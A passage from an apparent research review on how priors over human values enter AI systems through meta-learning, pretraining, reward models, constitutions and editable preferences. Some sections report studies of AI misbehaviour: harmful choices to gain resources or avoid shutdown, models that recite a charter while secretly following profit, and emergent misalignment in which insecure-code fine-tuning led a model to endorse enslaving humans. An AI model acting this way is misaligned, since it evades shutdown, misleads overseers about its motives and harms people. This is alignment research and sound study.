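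Xu and colleagues applied the same technique to rewards. Their method, MandRIL, searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on a few demonstrations lead to a reward function that explains further demonstrations of the same task. They tested it in simulated houses, where each task was to find an object or place, or to carry an object elsewhere. They trained it on 1,004 tasks and then gave it five demonstrations of each new one. Policies based on the inferred rewards succeeded in 77.3 per cent of new tasks in familiar houses and 82.6 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Policies based on rewards learned from scratch succeeded in 65.4 and 76.5 per cent.

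Using the earlier tasks was not enough by itself: when Xu and colleagues trained one reward network on all of them and then adapted it, the results were 60.8 and 73.3 per cent, worse than starting from scratch. In a simpler image-based environment, MandRIL's advantage disappeared once the learner had 20 demonstrations, as a prior's effect should when there is enough data to identify the answer. Taking more training steps on each new task helped, up to about 20 steps, so the overfitting that Well and colleagues found doesn't occur in every setting.

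MandRIL stores what it learned about people's intentions across the weights of a network, so people can dispute it before use only by questioning the list of training tasks. The method also returns a single reward function. The main function it shares with a stated prior is ranking hypotheses when demonstrations are scarce.

### Teaching a language model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' theorem. The assistant's task was to recommend one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each recommendation, the simulated user revealed the right choice, and after five rounds they tested the assistant on new flights. Each of the 624 possible users had a strong or weak preference for high or low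 values of each feature, or no preference. The program started with equal probabilities for all 624.

The program itself reached an accuracy of 81 per cent after five rounds. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, barely beat random guessing. Qiu and colleagues then trained it in one of two ways, using ten conversations per user. In one version the assistant always recommended the right flight, and in the other it recommended whatever the Bayesian program would have. They also tested the models on hotels and on real products from a web shop, which had not appeared in this training:

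| Gemma 2, accuracy after the final round | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the program's recommendations | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training on the program's recommendations, which are often wrong, works better than training on answers that are always right. The derivation above doesn't predict this, because with enough right answers, training should also lead to the Bayesian prediction. The likely reason is that single right answers are noisy. Early in a conversation, the right answer depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, whereas the program's recommendation averages over all the users who fit the evidence so far. With only 6,240 conversations, that probably makes a large difference.

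The transfer to web shopping is encouraging because nobody could write down a prior over everything shoppers might want. The skill that transferred was presumably updating on a user's choices, since a prior over flight preferences contains nothing about shirts. The new tasks also had the same form as the old one, with a fixed set of options and feedback after every round.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a prior inside these models. Simple classifiers could partly recover the Bayesian program's probabilities from the middle layers. The researchers then inserted the pattern of activity associated with a particular belief, such as a liking for low prices. In the model trained on the program's recommendations, the advice changed when the new belief required it, and otherwise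 stayed the same, in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the model trained on right answers, the figure was 52 per cent. Editing a single layer at a single word had no effect, so the edits had to cover eight layers and more than thirty words or word parts. People can partly read and change such a prior, but far less easily than a number in a table.

Language models without such training update unreliably. *BayesBench* (2026) found that smaller models changed their predictions too little as evidence accumulated, while larger ones could overshoot when the evidence was lopsided. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that language models' predictions also depend on the order of the examples, which Bayes' theorem rules out when the examples are independent. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their network's design so that it ignores the order of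 the data. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the evidence did not significantly change the trained models' accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues finally collected choices from 500 people. Every system's accuracy fell, including the Bayesian program's, mainly because the participants' choices often conflicted with their stated preferences. The program assumed that people always choose what they prefer, and the model trained to imitate it handled inconsistent choices better than the program did. The untuned models did surprisingly well from the first round but didn't improve after it. Qiu and colleagues think these models were relying on what most people like, such as cheap flights. The uniform prior had made a taste for expensive flights just as likely as a taste for cheap ones. The untuned models had picked up a better assumption from their earlier training, although nobody had written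 it down.

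## Pretraining and written principles as sources of assumptions about values

The untuned language models in the flight experiment probably favoured cheap flights because their training text contained so much about travellers and prices. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human comparisons and reinforcement learning. Most of the training data are used in pretraining, and they are full of remarks about what people want, regret and admire. A model therefore starts post-training with many assumptions about values that nobody has listed.

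### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that under plain reinforcement learning, which only maximises expected reward, the best policy always produces the single text with the highest score. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, such tuning makes models repetitive and less fluent.

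Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to response y, π(y) the probability under the tuned model, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the base model, and a large β means a weak penalty. Multiplying by β and merging the two sums gives

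β J(π) = −Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(β r(y)))].

The product π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its total over all responses, Z:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z.

Substituting this into the previous line gives

β J(π) = log Z − KL(π, π*).

Since log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π*, the best policy is π*. π* has the form of a posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(β × reward) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors.

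The comparison is exact when β = 1 and r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive. In that case, π* is the distribution of the base model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. A developer could get the same distribution without tuning by sampling texts from the base model and keeping each one with probability exp(r(y)).

An invented example shows how much the base model matters. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and there are three possible responses:

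| Response | Base model | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 0.80 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Point out its main flaw | 0.19 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Ask what the user needs from it | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

With β = 1, the response with the highest reward remains rare because the base model hardly ever gives it. In general, a response that is 1,000 times less probable than another under the base model needs 6.9/β more reward to become equally probable. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward.

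Real training follows the formula only loosely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain how reward grows during tuning and gives developers little help choosing settings.

### Why this is not a prior over reward functions

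The hypotheses in this formula are responses, so π₀ gives the probability that a text like this one continues with praise. A prior over reward functions would instead give the probability that the user wants honest criticism. Praise may be common in the training text because writers are polite to each other, so its frequency is weak evidence about what this user wants.

The uncertainty in π* also differs from a value learner's uncertainty about what the user wants. A value learner that assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting criticism and 0.4 to the user wanting encouragement can calculate that asking would help. A tuned model that criticises in six of ten samples and encourages in the other four has the same two numbers, but they are only the frequencies of its own responses. The calculation of π* assumes that a single reward function is correct, and the base model and that reward function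 determine how often the tuned model asks a question.

As a prior over responses, the base model updates by a known rule, at least in the ideal case. Anyone with access to the model can also compute the probability of a particular response, but cannot go through all possible responses. This rule does not infer values from human behaviour. That inference happens earlier, when developers train the reward model on human comparisons, and the reward model usually starts out as a language model too.

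### Values that reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reward model retains of the language model it was built on. They chose ten leading reward models with public weights, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma.

Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were positive, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues then ranked the words by score and compared two groups from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship).

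On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as it should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. Christian and colleagues class the effect size, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, as medium. Even the Llama-based models had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, while the Gemma-based models averaged five words of communion and none of agency.

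They repeated the test with a dictionary of moral terms. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on negative prompts, so for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models may differ in how highly they score such words in any answer rather than in what they treat as good.

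### Tracing the difference back

The developers of these reward models had used different data and methods, so the base models might not have been the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma themselves gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. The gap between agency and communion was already present in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

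They also used the tuning formula in reverse. If one model is π₁ and another π₂, we can ask which reward would turn the first into the second. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) log[π₂(y) / π₁(y)] + constant.

This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the weighted score identified all ten. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, they then computed the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" ranked highest, and "Love" ranked lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

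### How much preference data it takes

In the last experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences as training data, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model had moved towards words of agency and the Llama-based model towards words of communion.

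They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and about 100,000 or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the two still differed strikingly. That team had used a regulariser that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

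A base model acts somewhat like a prior over reward functions, because its influence shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The decline is slow, probably because most comparisons are barely relevant to the voter's broader values. A vote between two answers about a spreadsheet is little evidence of whether the voter cares more about freedom or love, so on such questions the reward model keeps the ranking it started with. Since the two reward models learned from the same votes but disagree, at least one of them must be wrong about the voters.

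The experiments cover only one-word answers and mainly two groups of values, and the retraining used only reward models of two or three billion parameters. Still, they show that a developer who picks a base model for its performance also picks a ranking of values, and can find out what that ranking is only by measuring it afterwards.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to choose these assumptions by changing the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines will predict treachery when it plays an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

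One model was trained on the ordinary collection of text, and another on the same collection with most of the text about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary collection plus invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. In one set of documents the AI behaved badly in a high-stakes situation, and in the other it considered behaving badly, decided against it and explained why.

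The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help the AI gain resources or avoid a shutdown. The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the rest.

| Base model trained on | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
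|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after all four models went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the good examples made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

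The result for bad examples is harder to explain. After post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what someone who read the documents in advance would have predicted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

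Training on the good examples lowered average performance on standard tests of ability by between two and four percentage points. The study's main weakness is that it measured models by their choices between two written options, which is far from acting over many steps with real tools. Even the questions without matching documents had the same format and covered similar topics. Post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use.

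The documents supply prior assumptions about how an AI assistant behaves, but not a prior distribution over what its user wants. A model trained on them could learn never to resist a shutdown without learning whether its user prefers cake. A critic can read a sample of the documents but can't realistically read them all, because there were almost 15 million.

### Principles from the start of pretraining

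In this field, a constitution is a document in which developers state how a model should behave and which values it should follow. Developers usually apply it after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) instead puts it into the pretraining text.

They took about 10 per cent of the documents in their collection, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. A language model given the constitution wrote a first-person comment on each one, citing the relevant articles. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and each appeared at a random point in its document, after a special marker. During post-training, the same marker preceded the assistant's replies, so that the model being trained would connect the assistant with the author of the comments.

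The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining. The early model followed the constitution more closely and did better on moral dilemmas that the comments did not cover. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can still get the drug. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model, like models trained without any comments, ranked learning and creativity highest.

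The early model's advantage on risky choices in these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on less text, and 19 points for the larger one. This hints that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Late insertion worked at least as well as early insertion for resisting users who try to trick a model into harmful answers.

Tice and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. After post-training, a model given the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of its training made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model given ten times as many examples spread throughout its training. The two results may be compatible. Late documents could be enough for situations like those they describe, while the dilemmas required the model to apply values to something new. But the studies also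 differ in their documents, model sizes and post-training, so this explanation is a guess.

Under Bayes' theorem, the order of independent observations makes no difference to the result. Yet Minder and colleagues' early and late models ended up with different values, even though both learned from exactly the same tokens. A developer who writes a constitution therefore has no rule for calculating what values a model will learn from it.

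A constitution usually leaves open how much weight each of its values should get when they conflict. In the drug trial, for example, it can require both honesty and care for patients without specifying how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A prior over reward functions would have to include a distribution over that relative weight. With a constitution, training determines the weight, and developers find out what it is by testing the model.

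Post-training determined how much of the earlier training's effect remained. Minder and colleagues post-trained on 300,000 conversations whose answers followed the same constitution. When they used ordinary answers instead, the connection between the assistant and the comments failed and the benefits shrank.

### When later training contradicts the principles

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much contradiction a written principle can withstand. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A fictional charter requires the AI to choose among qualified crews by rules such as giving work first to whoever has had the fewest voyages that year, rather than picking the cheapest crew.

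The main experiment used two versions of a model with about 110 billion parameters. One was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general training in following instructions, both learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew.

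These examples are partially identifiable data by design, because no number of them can show which motive produced the choices. The documents determined which motive each model followed. When the two motives later required different crews, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The written text thus played the role of a stated prior, ranking two hypotheses that the data cannot separate.

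Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, the profit model's preference for profit fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

They describe this as brittleness, but a Bayesian learner might well do the same. Only 164 of the 8,192 examples carry any information about the motive, and all of them favour profit. If each were only twice as probable under the profit motive, together they would favour it by about 10⁴⁹ to 1, enough to overturn almost any prior. To discount them, the learner would need a model of humans in which such examples are probably mistakes, for instance because the people who wrote them were in a hurry. The documents about the charter supplied a preference but did not explain how the examples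 might be wrong.

More worryingly, the change didn't show in conversation. The model that had switched to profit still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor way to find out which assumptions guide its choices.

Written rules also carried over poorly to cases without examples. In another experiment, the training examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The large model followed the other two 19 per cent of the time without the documents and 53 per cent with them. For a smaller model, the figures were 26 and 37 per cent. The gain shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

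The effect also depended on the method of later training. In a third model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 per cent over a control when the model then learned from examples, and by 8 per cent when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, but still picked the cheapest crew.

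Most of these results come from one training run per condition in a single artificial task, and companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* found that documents about its constitution improved behaviour on new tasks and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning.

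### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training examples can also convey an assumption that nobody intended. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) cites experiments in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved maliciously on subjects unrelated to programming, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

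We can describe it as another case of data that fit several hypotheses. Code with a hidden flaw could come from a programmer who is careless, following an exercise, or trying to do harm. The developers had only code in mind, but malice also explains the examples and implies much more about other subjects. Enough examples that each slightly favour malice might outweigh even a strong prior against it, just as enough photographs of huskies on snow could outweigh the labellers' judgement. This is an interpretation, and nobody can yet read such probabilities from a network.

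The effect spreads further in some models than in others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) remarks that open models seem far less prone to it than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against it. The model behaved well in two-choice questions, but malice evidently remained a plausible explanation for bad code.

### Steering a reward model with examples

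An ordinary reward model is fixed once training ends, so someone who disagrees with its assumptions has to retrain it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that takes example preferences as part of its input. A user can adjust it without changing its weights by supplying a few pairs of answers and marking the better one in each.

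For a new pair, let z be the probability that the first answer is better by the standard in the examples. The reward model returns a distribution over z instead of a single estimate. It gives each answer a quality score and a confidence score. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two quality scores into the mean of the distribution, μ, and the confidence scores determine how narrow the distribution is.

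Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the answer that the rater preferred, and penalises it for moving away from a prior. The prior makes all values of z equally likely, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest at a definite value of μ. With one of the settings they used, it is

μ = (N + 1) / (N + 2).

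The target is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after sixteen, so training does not push the model to become completely certain. The formula counts examples but ignores their content. Sixteen examples about politeness therefore allow as much confidence about a safety question as sixteen examples about safety, unless the network has learned to tell the difference.

Adding examples raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. On moral dilemmas, the model's probabilities matched the mixture of preferences in the examples more closely than the probabilities from a language model acting as a judge did.

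This restores an adjustable source of assumptions and some uncertainty for an agent to act on. But the stated prior covers only the probability that one answer beats another, and a uniform prior on that probability contains no view about what people value. The assumptions about values remain in the network. Hong, Tang and Wang started from models that had only been pretrained, to avoid biased preferences from post-training. One of them was the small Llama model in which Christian and colleagues had already found a leaning towards agency.

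### Preferences that people can read and edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues aim for readability. They begin with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than to alphabetical order, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. Their solution relies on language models usually giving sensible reasons for a choice when asked in words.

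In one method, a language model looks at many pairs of options, lists reasons for choosing each option, and condenses those reasons into a few dimensions. For moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions include privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The language model then judges which options score higher on each dimension. The method uses these judgements to find a direction for each dimension among the 4,096 numbers that represent each option inside a network. It can then describe a person's preferences with ten named weights instead of thousands of unnamed ones.

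After each choice, the program shows what it would infer, for example that the person likes emotional films. The person can reject the inference or change "like" to "indifferent". The program averages these responses into a set of weights m and then looks for the weights w that minimise

−log P(choices | w) + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ² + (μ/2) Σ (wᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where μ is now the strength of the person's edits. By the equivalence between penalties and Gaussian priors, the last two terms amount to a Gaussian prior with mean μm/(λ + μ) and variance 1/(λ + μ). With λ = μ = 1, someone whose edits put the weight on privacy at 2 starts with an expected weight of 1.

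Strictly speaking, the edits are a second kind of evidence, not a prior, because they come after the choices and respond to them. The method assumes that people describe their own tastes correctly, but it lets a person correct an inference before the program acts on it.

In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. Restricting the model to the ten named dimensions raised its accuracy on other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. Edits brought a further gain in three of four cases:

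| Kind of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Choose a level from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the program had seen few choices, which is when information in a prior should help most. In the one case where the edits did not improve accuracy, participants still clearly preferred the edited summary of their tastes. People may therefore approve a description of their values that predicts their choices no better than the one it replaced.

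The method ranks the explanations that the choices do not rule out, and it has an explicit rule for combining edits with choices. Unlike the steerable reward model, it returns a single set of weights without uncertainty. The language model that names the dimensions also introduces its own assumptions, and nobody can edit the weight of a value it leaves out. Such omissions could matter most for chatbots. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to language models' answers, fifteen dimensions such as conciseness and clarity covered only 6 per cent of the variation between answers. The researchers have not yet tested those dimensions with people.
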